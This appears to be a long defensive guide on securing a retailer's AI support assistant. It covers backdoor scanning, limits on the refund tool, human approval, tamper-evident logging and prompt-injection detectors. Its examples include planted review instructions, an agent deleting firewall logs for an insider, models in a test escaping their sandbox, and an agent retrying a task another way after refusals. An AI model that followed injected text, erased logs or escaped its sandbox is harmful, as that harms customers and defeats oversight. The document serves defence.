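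When the retailer downloads a finished model, it usually can't inspect the training data, so it would have to look for a backdoor in the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a way to do this that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to poison them.

The scanner first prompts the model with the markers that normally begin a conversation and collects the output. This text often includes fragments of the poisoned examples, so the scanner tries pieces of it as possible triggers. It identifies a real trigger by two signs: the model's output becomes much more predictable, and its attention, which determines how strongly each word influences the others, concentrates on the trigger in an unusual pattern. The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does.

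The method detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) when the backdoor made the model produce a fixed phrase, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%, by the same reasoning as for clean trials in security tests. The method is less reliable when the backdoor can produce many different outputs, such as insecure code, and a backdoor in a refund assistant might well do this. Researchers planted the tested backdoors themselves, and an attacker who has read the paper might be able to train a model that doesn't leak its poisoned examples.

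The scanner needs the model's weights and collects text that the model generates. The retailer could use it on an open-weight chat model it runs itself, but not on a model it rents or on its embedding model, which produces no text. For those two models, the retailer depends on the developer's care with its training data and on limits outside the model that hold even if a trigger works.

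## Limiting permissions and recording what the system does

A backdoored model, or one that follows an instruction planted in a review, can do only what the software around it allows. The retailer therefore largely determines how much damage an attack can do by choosing which systems the assistant can reach, on whose behalf it can act and how much money its actions can involve. The retailer also needs a record of what the assistant did, because a refund triggered by an attacker looks like any other refund in the payment system.

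### A separate identity for each agent

A payment system or database identifies an agent by its account and credential, such as a secret key. If every AI tool uses the same account, each tool gets all of that account's permissions. For example, if the support assistant shares a key with the program that summarises reviews for the marketing team, the summariser can issue refunds too. The logs won't show which program issued a refund, and cancelling the key after an attack stops both.

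The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The company should also keep a registry of its agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. The comparison could reveal a test version of the assistant that an engineer forgot to switch off.

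The agencies also advise replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete. The leaked key behind the second attack on LiteLLM still worked months later. If it had lasted an hour, it would have been useless to almost anyone who found it. For the retailer, short-lived credentials could work like this:

1. A customer logs in and opens a chat. The login service issues a *token*, here meaning a signed statement that names the assistant, the customer and the permitted actions, and that expires after ten minutes.
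2. When the model's output contains a refund request, the retailer's code sends the request and the token to a refund service.
3. The refund service checks the signature, the expiry time and the registry, and then the rules for this particular refund.
4. If the chat goes on for longer, the code asks for a new token, which the login service issues only if the customer is still logged in.

The token never goes into the prompt, so an attacker can't get the model to reveal it. Customers are harder to verify by email because a sender's address is weak evidence of identity. The retailer could answer emailed refund requests with a link to log in.

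The checks in step 3 have to happen for every request. In the agencies' support-ticket scenario, the agent kept relying on permissions it had checked at start-up. If the retailer's assistant worked that way and a manager turned off refunds at 2 p.m., it could go on paying them until somebody restarted it, and the retailer would miss its target of "refunds off within 15 minutes". However, checking every request creates a new point of failure. If the service that checks the rules fails, the safe choice is to refuse all refunds until it works again, which most customers would tolerate for an hour.

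The United States has no finished guide to agent identity. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a part of NIST, proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), and is still requesting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The retailer needn't wait for one. In a post about those comments, NIST writes that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades.

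### The confused deputy

An agent with its own identity can still use its authority for the wrong person. In the Five Eyes scenario about a procurement agent, the finance system confirms that the agent may approve payments, but nothing checks who requested them. An attacker who has compromised a minor tool can therefore get a payment approved by sending the agent carefully worded requests. This makes the agent a "confused deputy", the pattern that David C compared to prompt injection.

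The usual remedy is to send the user's identity along with the agent's and allow an action only if both have permission. Although the assistant may look up any order, it can then reach only the current customer's orders during the chat, because customers may look up only their own. The workplace assistants that Beede attacked lacked this protection.

This remedy does much less against indirect injection. Suppose an honest customer asks about a kettle and the assistant reads a review planted by an attacker. Any request the assistant then makes carries the customer's identity, so the attacker can use the injected text to do whatever that customer could do, such as refund an order they wanted to keep or change their delivery address. The retailer therefore also needs limits on the actions themselves.

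### Redesigning the refund tool

Suppose the first version of the refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a card number from the model and passes them to the payment system, which rejects only amounts above $4,200, the price of the retailer's most expensive product. Suppose also that an attacker finds a text that makes the model issue a refund, and uses it 200 times in 24 hours, or about once every seven minutes, before anyone notices. The worst loss in a day is 200 × $4,200, or $840,000. The earlier estimate of $84,000 a month assumed 20 attacks that each triggered a single refund, whereas here the attacker reuses one text all day.

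The retailer could start by capping refunds that no human has approved at $50, which would reduce the worst loss to $10,000. The cap should apply to the whole order, because otherwise the model could pay a $200 refund in four parts. An agent may split a refund this way even without an attacker. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, one interviewee described refusing several requests from an agent, which then continued with another approach.

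A daily limit on total refunds caps the loss no matter how many refunds an attacker triggers. If the assistant normally pays 100 refunds a day averaging $30, a limit of $5,000 leaves room for a busy day. The refund service must check the day's total and add the new refund to it in a single operation. If it reads the total first and updates it after paying, two $30 requests that arrive together when the total is $4,960 could both pass and exceed the limit. An attacker could also use up the limit early in the day, forcing honest customers to wait. A lower limit for each customer makes this harder.

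Next, the retailer can move two decisions from the model to the refund service. The service reads the customer's identity from the token and refuses to refund any order that belongs to someone else. It also ignores any card number the model supplies and refunds only the card that paid for the order. The retailer could still lose up to $5,000, because a planted review could trigger refunds for many honest customers. But the money would go to those customers' cards, so the attacker would gain nothing. A thief would have to buy goods first, and could get back at most $500 from ten orders.

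Finally, an employee has to approve any refund above $50. This lets the assistant help with expensive products, but it also raises the worst possible loss, because employees can be fooled. If attackers submit 20 requests for $4,200 each in a day and staff wrongly approve a quarter of them, the retailer loses $21,000, more than four times the limit on automatic refunds. Approved refunds therefore need their own daily limit, for example $10,000, after which requests wait until the next day.

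| Rule added to the refund tool | Worst loss in a day | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | $840,000 | 200 refunds × $4,200 |
| Cap of $50 per order | $10,000 | 200 refunds × $50 |
| Total of $5,000 a day | $5,000 | The daily total |
| Only the requesting customer's orders, paid to the original card | $5,000, of which a thief with ten orders could keep $500 | The daily total; 10 orders × $50 |
| Human approval above $50, up to $10,000 a day | $15,000, if staff approve every fraudulent request | $5,000 + $10,000 |

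With the final version, the retailer could lose $15,000, less than 2% of the $840,000 it could lose with the first. Estimating the larger figure required guesses about the attacker. The smaller one depends only on limits that the retailer sets and ordinary code enforces, so it would be the same even if the model obeyed every injected instruction it read.

The retailer could reduce the loss further by holding each refund for a few hours, so that staff could cancel a suspicious batch before any money left. Customers are used to waiting days for card refunds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by reversibility, impact and likelihood, and a delay makes a refund reversible.

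The order-lookup tool should also be limited to returning the details the assistant needs. A delivery status is enough to answer most questions, and keeping the customer's home address out of the prompt prevents the model from leaking it.

### How well people review what they approve

Evidence suggests that human approval is a weak safeguard against dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused commands from the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a pattern called *approval fatigue*.

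Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and the retailer's employees might take more care with the company's money. Even so, Anthropic found that its real users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it's hard to believe they read all of them closely.

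*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the file contains.

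People seem to review an agent's requests better when the requests are rare and about something they can judge. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the coding agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Part of that gap may be because plans more often deserve rejection, but the retailer's $50 threshold should still help. If ten requests a day exceed it, an employee can spend five minutes on each and finish in under an hour. The same employee would soon be approving requests without reading them if the assistant needed approval for every order it looked up.

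The approval screen matters too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless on their own. In its example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file would refuse.

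In one experiment, 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests from an AI agent, half of them malicious, on one of four screens. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the malicious requests. With the user's original instruction and a complete log of the agent's steps, they approved 32.5%. When the screen also had a statement connecting the relevant steps to explain the action's overall effect, they approved 24.2%. More information fairly clearly helped people reject malicious requests, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Compared with the short description, the statement of effect raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33 and lowered approvals of legitimate requests from 91.7% to 85.8%.

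Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the malicious requests, so the retailer needs a daily total for approved refunds. Its screen should show the customer's own words, the order, the card, and any text from outsiders that the assistant read before making the request. These details should come from the retailer's records rather than the model's summary, which an attacker may have influenced. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show whether an action is recoverable, with stronger warnings when it isn't. An approval should cover only the exact order and amount on the screen, so nobody can change them afterwards.

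The retailer can test its reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a made-up refund request that shows signs of fraud and pays nothing if approved. If the reviewers approve most of these requests, the retailer should lower the daily limit on approved refunds until it fixes the review process.

### What a gateway, an application and an operating system can record

A *gateway* is a server that passes requests from an agent to its models and tools and can apply rules to them. Kube Agentic Networking is a project for Kubernetes, the widely used software for running programs across many servers. Its proposal *Observability in Agentic Networking* describes an agent that asks to delete a customer's data. The gateway finds no rule that allows the request, so it returns an error and records the reason as "default-deny", all within 17 milliseconds. A shared identifier links this record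 to the agent's own, which gives the status of the same tool call as "OK". An investigator who had only the agent's record might conclude that the agent had deleted the data.

The retailer's own code around the model, called the application, can record what led to a request. The operating system can record what programs on the server do, whether or not they involve AI.

| Place | What it can record | What it usually can't record |
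|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Requests to models and tools, and the rule that allowed or blocked each one | Anything that takes another route |
| Application | The customer, the conversation, the prompt version, the retrieved documents and any approval | What other programs on the server do |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections made | Which customer or document led to them |

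A control can inspect only what passes through it. The malware in LiteLLM sent stolen credentials straight to the attackers' web address, so a gateway that handled only tool calls would not have recorded the theft. The operating system could have recorded the extra Python processes and the connection. A thief with the payment key could also issue refunds from another computer and bypass the refund tool's limits. The retailer should give that key only to the refund service, set the payment system to accept requests only from there, and block any outgoing connection that the assistant's servers don't need.

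Network restrictions can be bypassed. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models, with some of their usual safeguards deliberately turned off, left their restricted environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. They reached the internet partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally. A support assistant is very unlikely to attempt this, but a human intruder might. Comparing records from different systems helps detect such a bypass. If the payment system lists 140 refunds for a day and the refund service lists only 100, somebody has found a way to issue refunds without going through the refund service.

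### A log record and how investigators use it

ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions but leaves most of the details to them. The table shows an invented record of one refund, with the matching field names from OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* list. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data.

| Field | OpenTelemetry name | Example | Question it helps to answer |
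|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Part of every record | 12 November 2026, 14:03:22 UTC | When did the attack start? |
| User | None in this list | cust-7f3a | Whose account did it affect? |
| Agent identity | `gen_ai.agent.id` | support-assistant-2 | Which agent acted, and which credentials should staff cancel? |
| Model version | `gen_ai.response.model` | chat-model-2026-10-01 | Did the problem begin with a new model? |
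| Prompt version | `gen_ai.prompt.name` | support-v41 | Did a change to the system prompt cause it? |
| Retrieved documents | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | returns-policy-7, order-58213, review-90417 | Which text contained the instruction? |
| Tool and arguments | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | issue_refund, order 58213, $49.50 | What did the agent try to do? |
| Policy decision | None in this list | Allowed by rule "own order, under $50" | Which rule let it through? |
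| Approval | None in this list | Not required | Did an employee approve it, and who? |
| Token count | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 9,400 in, 310 out | Was the input unusually long, or did the agent repeat itself? |

Suppose the finance team notices 60 refunds of just under $50 for the same kettle, each to a different customer and card. An investigator lists the documents that the assistant retrieved and finds review-90417 in 57 of the 60 conversations, although it rarely appears in others. The earliest of these conversations shows roughly when the attack began. Conversations that include the review but no refund show how often it failed. From the payment records alone, the investigator might have suspected a faulty batch of kettles.

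The model name in the log should be the model that actually answered, and OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. An identifier isn't enough for a retrieved document, because an attacker who posts a malicious review can edit it after the attack. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends also recording each document's rank in the search results, its source and a hash of the retrieved passage. In one of its examples, which is close to the retailer's case, an attacker uses hidden text in a product review to tell an agent that the user has authorised a payment. The paper doesn't test its recommendation, but the reasoning is sound. OpenTelemetry's recommended minimum for a document is only an identifier and a relevance score, so the retailer would have to add the other fields.

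Kube Agentic Networking proposes standard fields for the outcome of a policy decision ("allow" or "deny") and the name of the rule. Records of refused requests are as valuable as records of successful ones, because an attacker's early failures may be the only warning.

### Using the OpenTelemetry conventions

Shared field names let the retailer change its model provider or monitoring company without rewriting every search and alert, but the names are still changing. Wang (2026) writes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June and had made no official release there by 21 August. OpenTelemetry has already replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, though the Kubernetes proposal still uses the old name. An alert that searches for a renamed field by its old name stops finding anything without visibly failing,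 so the retailer should use a fixed version of the conventions and test its alerts after every update.

Default settings are a bigger problem for security. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, logging software should not record prompts or answers unless the operator turns this on, and recording tool arguments is also optional. A retailer that kept these defaults could have a record that the assistant called the refund tool, but no record of the order or the amount. Many monitoring systems also keep only a sample of requests. This works for measuring speed, but with a 10% sample the investigator would have about six of the 60 suspicious refunds. The retailer should keep a record of every tool call that moves money or changes an account.

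### Logs that the agent cannot alter

In another Five Eyes scenario, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs even when the person asking is outside the IT group. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a human has reviewed it.

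At the retailer, the refund service and the gateway should write the records because they handle the actual requests. The model's description of its own actions should never replace those records. The refund service and the gateway should send each record immediately to storage under a separate account, where they can add records but not change or delete them. An intruder who takes over the assistant's server then can't erase the records already in storage.

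The storage program can reveal tampering by linking each record to the one before it. For each record, it calculates hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous record. If someone changes an old record, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. An intruder who controls the storage could recalculate the whole chain or cut off its end, so the retailer should copy the latest hash to another system every few minutes. The chain can't detect records that were false when written, so an intruder who takes over the refund service can still add false entries.

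### Privacy and retention

An investigator would like the full text of every conversation, because identifiers alone don't show the wording of a planted instruction. But those conversations contain names, addresses, complaints and sometimes card numbers or details of an illness that customers typed without being asked. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include insiders with access to logs among the likely attackers. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the retailer also has to justify what it collects and how long it keeps the data.

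The most useful compromise is to keep the conversation text in a separate store with stricter access, and to log only the fields in the table and a reference to the conversation. OpenTelemetry recommends this arrangement for production systems that handle sensitive data. Most staff who investigate a slow server or a failed refund never need the text. The retailer can require those who do to give a reason and get a second person's agreement, and can log each time someone opens a conversation.

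The retailer can also remove some details before storing anything. Card numbers are easy to recognise and investigators rarely need them. Investigators are more likely to need email addresses, since the address to which an attacker tried to send data may be the best clue. The program could replace each address with a *keyed hash*, a hash that also depends on a secret key, so that investigators can tell when the same address appears twice. An ordinary hash would give little protection to data such as phone numbers, because anyone could hash every possible number and compare the results. The log can also identify each customer by a code, with a separate table linking codes to names. European law still treats such data as personal as long as the retailer can link it to someone.

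A company could also keep the text only of conversations in which the assistant called a sensitive tool or a rule blocked something. This would greatly reduce both the private data it stores and its storage costs. However, it would miss attacks like the phishing message in Bunq's assistant, which needed no payment tool. It would be safer to keep everything for a short time and the sensitive conversations for longer.

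The Five Eyes guidance sets no retention period. Meta took 44 days to discover the attacks on its support assistant, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the first two weeks of a similar attack. The payment card industry's standard requires merchants to keep audit logs from systems that handle card data for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. The EU's AI Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to keep those systems' logs for at least six months. The retailer could reasonably keep the full text for 90 days and the other fields for a year, and let investigators preserve the text of conversations linked to an incident for longer.

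European customers can also ask the retailer to delete their data, which conflicts with keeping a log that nobody can alter. Separate storage solves most of this problem, because the retailer can delete the text and the entry that links the customer's code to a name without breaking the chain of hashes. Investigators can still see that the assistant paid $49.50 after reading review-90417, but they can no longer identify who received the money.

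## Detecting malicious instructions in text

After an attack, the retailer's logs can show which review contained the malicious instruction. A *detector*, a program that scores text by how likely it is to be malicious, might find the instruction before the assistant reads the review. More than a dozen detectors are free to download, and some do extremely well on published tests. They are much less impressive on traffic like the retailer's, where 999 of every 1,000 items are harmless.

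### From a score to a decision

A detector reads a text and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, which the operator's code compares with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, a review that scores 0.1 passes. When a review scores 0.92, the code can block it by leaving it out of the prompt, or flag it, which means letting it through but recording an alert or restricting what the assistant may do next.

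In an example from the documentation for OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the assistant requests a weather lookup. The check returns a confidence of 0.1, below the threshold of 0.7, so it flags nothing. Cloudflare's hosted detector instead gives likely attacks *low* scores, and its sample rule blocks anything below 20. An engineer who assumed that high scores meant attacks there too would block harmless messages and let attacks through.

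The retailer should score each review, email and tool result separately, before its code adds them to the prompt. The full prompt also includes the retailer's own system instructions, which a detector could mistake for malicious ones.

### Four ways to build a detector

The simplest detectors are lists of patterns, such as phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) includes one as a baseline in its comparison of detectors. On the ordinary test data, it raised no false alarms but caught only 3.5% of attacks. It also flagged 23% of harmless prompts about security topics. Attackers can easily evade pattern rules by rewording, and a customer who writes "please ignore my previous email" could trigger one by accident.

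Companies usually detect malicious instructions with small classifiers. These are language models, typically with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters, trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. They are fast and cheap to run. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports average times of about 44 milliseconds per text for Prompt Guard 2, a free classifier from Meta, and 3.9 seconds for GPT-5.5 on the same task.

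A large general-purpose model used in this way is called a *judge*. Its advantage is that it can consider the customer's request along with the text being checked. For example, "Issue a refund" is normal in a customer's message but suspicious in a product review. However, a judge also reads the attacker's words and may follow them.

A model can often detect attacks that it would fall for, because recognising an instruction and resisting it are fairly separate abilities. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models web pages containing injections, once with an ordinary task and once with a request to say whether the page contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the injection, it flagged the same page when asked to check for an attack.

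Judges are expensive, though. Chen and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 pages at $0.18 for a small classifier on a rented processor and between $19 and $181 for leading commercial models. At those rates, checking a million items a month would cost $180 with the classifier and between $19,000 and $181,000 with the commercial models. The retailer's reviews and delivery notes are shorter than web pages, so it would pay less.

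The fourth kind of detector reads a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a detector that uses 200 clean examples to measure how activations normally change from one layer of the model to the next, then flags unusual changes. It caught every plain-text injection in the paper's email and coding tests. But in the tests on backdoored models, it also flagged 12–16% of harmless inputs. At that rate, the retailer would get at least 120,000 false alarms a month.

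*PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a detection method for assistants with a single purpose, such as customer service. The method compares a model's activations on permitted and forbidden requests, then looks for signs of the forbidden kind. For a recipe assistant, a request for a cake recipe would be permitted and a question about recycling would be forbidden. The method missed under 1% of attacks in the paper's tests. It might do worse against the retailer's main threat, injected refund requests, because these fall within a support assistant's purpose.

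A retailer that rents its model can't read the model's activations, because the provider returns only text. It could run a small open-weight model on the same text and read that model's activations instead. This might reveal that the text contains an attack, but not whether the rented model is following the attack's instructions.

A detection method can work well on attacks that fail but poorly on those that succeed, or the reverse, according to Gupta and Tembey (2026) in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. They adapted five activation-based methods to two open models and scored each by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. Random guessing would score 0.5. On one of the models, a method trained to recognise the presence of an injection scored 0.898 on failed attacks but only 0.637 on successful ones. A method that measured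 whether the model's attention had moved away from the user's task scored 0.691 on failed attacks and 0.949 on successful ones.

One plausible explanation is that both the detector and the model easily recognise blatant attacks, so the detector often catches attacks the model would have refused anyway. If so, a detector's overall detection rate overstates the protection it adds. A detector that catches 900 of the retailer's 1,000 malicious items may catch far fewer than 18 of the 20 that get past the model.

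### Why most alerts are false

A detector's *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of attacks it flags, and its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless items it flags. An employee who opens an alert wants to know the detector's *precision*, the chance that the alert is a real attack.

Suppose N items arrive and the base rate of attacks is b. There are then N × b attacks, of which the detector flags TPR × N × b. There are N × (1 − b) harmless items, of which it flags FPR × N × (1 − b). Precision is the number of flagged attacks divided by the number of flagged items. N cancels out, leaving:

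precision = TPR × b / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

The retailer receives a million items a month, of which 1,000 are malicious, so the base rate b is 0.001. Suppose its detector catches nearly all attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1.33%. It flags about 1,000 attacks and about 13,300 harmless items (0.0133 × 999,000). Precision is therefore 1,000 / 14,300, or 7%, so about 13 of every 14 alerts are false.

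The 1.33% comes from the precision figures that Shire and Kim report for the best detector they trained. Its precision is 0.893 when one item in ten is an attack, 0.431 at one in 100, and 0.070 at one in 1,000. Precision falls because attacks make up a smaller share of the traffic, not because the detector gets worse.

The table shows how the retailer's results depend on the false-positive rate.

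| False-positive rate | False alarms a month | Precision if it catches all 1,000 attacks | Precision if it catches 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 2% | 1% |
| 1.33% | 13,287 | 7% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 91% | 83% |

Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises precision more than missing half the attacks lowers it. When attacks are rare, precision reaches 50% only if the false-positive rate falls to about the base rate multiplied by the true-positive rate.

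Most published scores don't show how low precision is when attacks are rare. The most common score is *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate, which developers usually calculate on test sets where about half the items are attacks. GPT-6 Astra had an F1 of 0.92 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.87 on one version of the web pages that Chen and colleagues used. The paper's other figures imply that Astra caught about 97% of attacks and flagged 14% of harmless pages, while Opus caught 80% and flagged 4%. At the retailer's base rate, Astra would raise about 143,000 false alarms a month and Opus about 40,000. Opus's precision would be almost three times as high as Astra's, but still only 2%.

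AUROC can mislead in the same way. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. When set to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one, even though 2% of cases were attacks, which is 20 times the retailer's base rate.

Some evidence suggests that detectors also have low precision in real use. Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, collected about 1.09 million distinct web pages read by a working browser agent and marked as suspicious by its classifier or a set of keyword patterns. Three language models then voted on each page and confirmed an injection in only 5.3% of the pages. The keyword patterns were deliberately loose, so this isn't the precision of a carefully tuned detector. But even if every confirmed page had come from the classifier,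 only about one in ten of the pages it flagged would have contained an attack.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

The false-positive rate also depends on what the harmless text is about. Shire and Kim tested seven detectors, three of which they trained themselves. On ordinary test data, their best one reached an F1 of 0.988 and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts. But it flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts chosen from three public collections because they mentioned subjects such as security, instructions or system prompts. It also flagged 48% of another 600 harmless prompts that the researchers wrote to resemble attacks.

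Both sets are deliberately hard, and Shire and Kim warn against using the results to predict performance on ordinary traffic. The retailer's customers rarely ask how to write a system prompt, but their messages are full of instructions, and some mention passwords or ask the company to disregard an earlier request. The retailer's false-positive rate could therefore easily exceed 1.2%.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. About a third of the harmless prompts in the two sets scored above 0.9, so a threshold high enough to pass them would also pass many attacks. The best detector flagged at least 15% of the 872 public prompts at every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or more, and 23% on average over five training runs. Shire and Kim also retrained it with 419 extra examples of harmless text that resembled attacks. False alarms fell from 48% to 0.1% on the prompts they had written,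 but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. The detector had apparently learned the style of the new examples rather than the difference between mentioning an attack and making one. A vendor that reports fixing its false alarms may have a detector with the same flaw, so the retailer should test it on text the vendor has never seen.

### Detectors on tool outputs

The retailer's assistant also reads order records and delivery statuses, which look very different from the prompts in most test sets. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (October 2026), Liu tested 15 detectors on this kind of text.

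Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in two simulated environments for agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without using a language model. Every result was harmless because nobody had planted any attacks. Liu then planted attacks and repeated the calls. In τ-bench, Liu put the attacks in product names that a marketplace seller could have written. τ-bench is particularly relevant to the retailer because it simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A third test, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and code.

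The table shows five of the detectors. The false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold. The other columns show the share of attacks caught when the threshold allows 1% false positives on that test.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
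| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A buyer who looked only at BIPIA results would choose PIGuard, which misses nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. PIGuard was trained on 1,116 BIPIA examples, so it was good at finding attacks in that kind of document. Its training data also included most of the attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. It caught 52% of the τ-bench attacks that were in its training data and 56% of those that weren't, so training on the wording didn't help once the surrounding text changed. Horizon-Labs was trained on text resembling tool outputs, and it scored highest on both AgentDojo and τ-bench even though its training data included none of their attacks.

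False alarms were more predictable, in that detectors that raised many on one simulation tended to raise many on the other. However, false alarm rates on ordinary prose did not predict the rates on the simulations. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 67% of the τ-bench results. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message stating only that a password had been updated. Because a task can need several tool calls, PIGuard's false alarms on 30% of the AgentDojo results would have interrupted 60% of the tasks.

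Horizon-Labs had no false alarms in 339 AgentDojo results, but by the 3/n rule its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.9%. At a million items a month, that rate would produce about 9,000 false alarms.

### Sending uncertain cases to a second reviewer

An operator could use a fast classifier for the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a slower, better reviewer. Lan and colleagues at eBay tested this on 47,611 examples, comparing two versions of Prompt Guard 2, GPT-5.5 as a judge, and Jev, a model its developer trained to give reliable probabilities.

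At a 1% false-positive rate, the four detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of the attacks. This is far below Prompt Guard 2's results on Liu's simulations, mainly because the test set is different. This set is deliberately difficult and very unlike a retailer's inbox. Attacks make up 88% of it, and most of them come from BIPIA, where Liu also found Prompt Guard 2 weak. Many of the harmless examples resemble attacks, so keeping the false-positive rate at 1% requires a very high threshold.

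The results for uncertain cases are more worrying, because the classifiers were often confident when they were wrong. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave the attacks it missed an average probability of only 1% of being attacks, so a rule that sends scores between 0.3 and 0.7 to a reviewer would skip most of them. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, Lan and colleagues had to send about 92% of all inputs to GPT-5.5, and the combined system still rejected more than 40% of harmless inputs. This was partly because they had told GPT-5.5 to put avoiding missed attacks above almost everything else. In an earlier calibration test, it had rejected 98.6% of harmless inputs.

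Even a well-calibrated score needs adjusting for how rare attacks are at the retailer before it can be read as a probability. If half the texts in a test set are attacks, and 90% of the texts that score 0.9 are attacks, then attacks are nine times as likely as harmless texts to get that score. At the retailer, harmless texts outnumber attacks by 999 to one, so the chance that a text with this score is an attack is 9 / (9 + 999), or 0.9%.

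### Long documents

Detectors can also fail on long texts, such as emails with years of quoted replies. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on long papers, résumés, code changes and email threads, with 100 artificial documents of each type. On the email threads, Prompt Guard 2 caught every attack but also flagged 95% of the clean threads. Its predecessor flagged 1% of the clean threads but missed 98% of the attacks. Most of the other detectors also did well on one measure and badly on the other, and they failed in much the same way on real documents. The benchmark is deliberately hard, since the malicious instruction is a tiny part of a very long text.

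One cause of false alarms in long documents is that each document is checked in many pieces, and an error on any piece flags the whole document. Many detectors can process only a few hundred words at a time, so engineers split a document into overlapping windows and flag it if any window's score exceeds the threshold. If errors are independent and each window has a false-positive rate of p, a document with N windows has a false-positive rate of 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. Under this formula, a 1% rate per window gives a 98% rate for the document.

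Overlapping windows share most of their words, so their errors are not independent and the true figure would be lower. Still, the formula requires a rate of about 0.0025% per window to keep the document's rate at 1%. The retailer should therefore set separate thresholds for short reviews and long email threads, and remove quoted replies it has already checked.

### When attackers adapt

Most of these evaluations tested detectors against fixed attacks written without knowledge of the detector, but real attackers adapt. Liu therefore describes the study's detection rates as upper bounds. Chen and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on agents rather than detectors. The original injections worked on at most 4% of tasks. After an automated attacker revised them in response to each failure, they worked on 31% to 95% of tasks, depending on the model.

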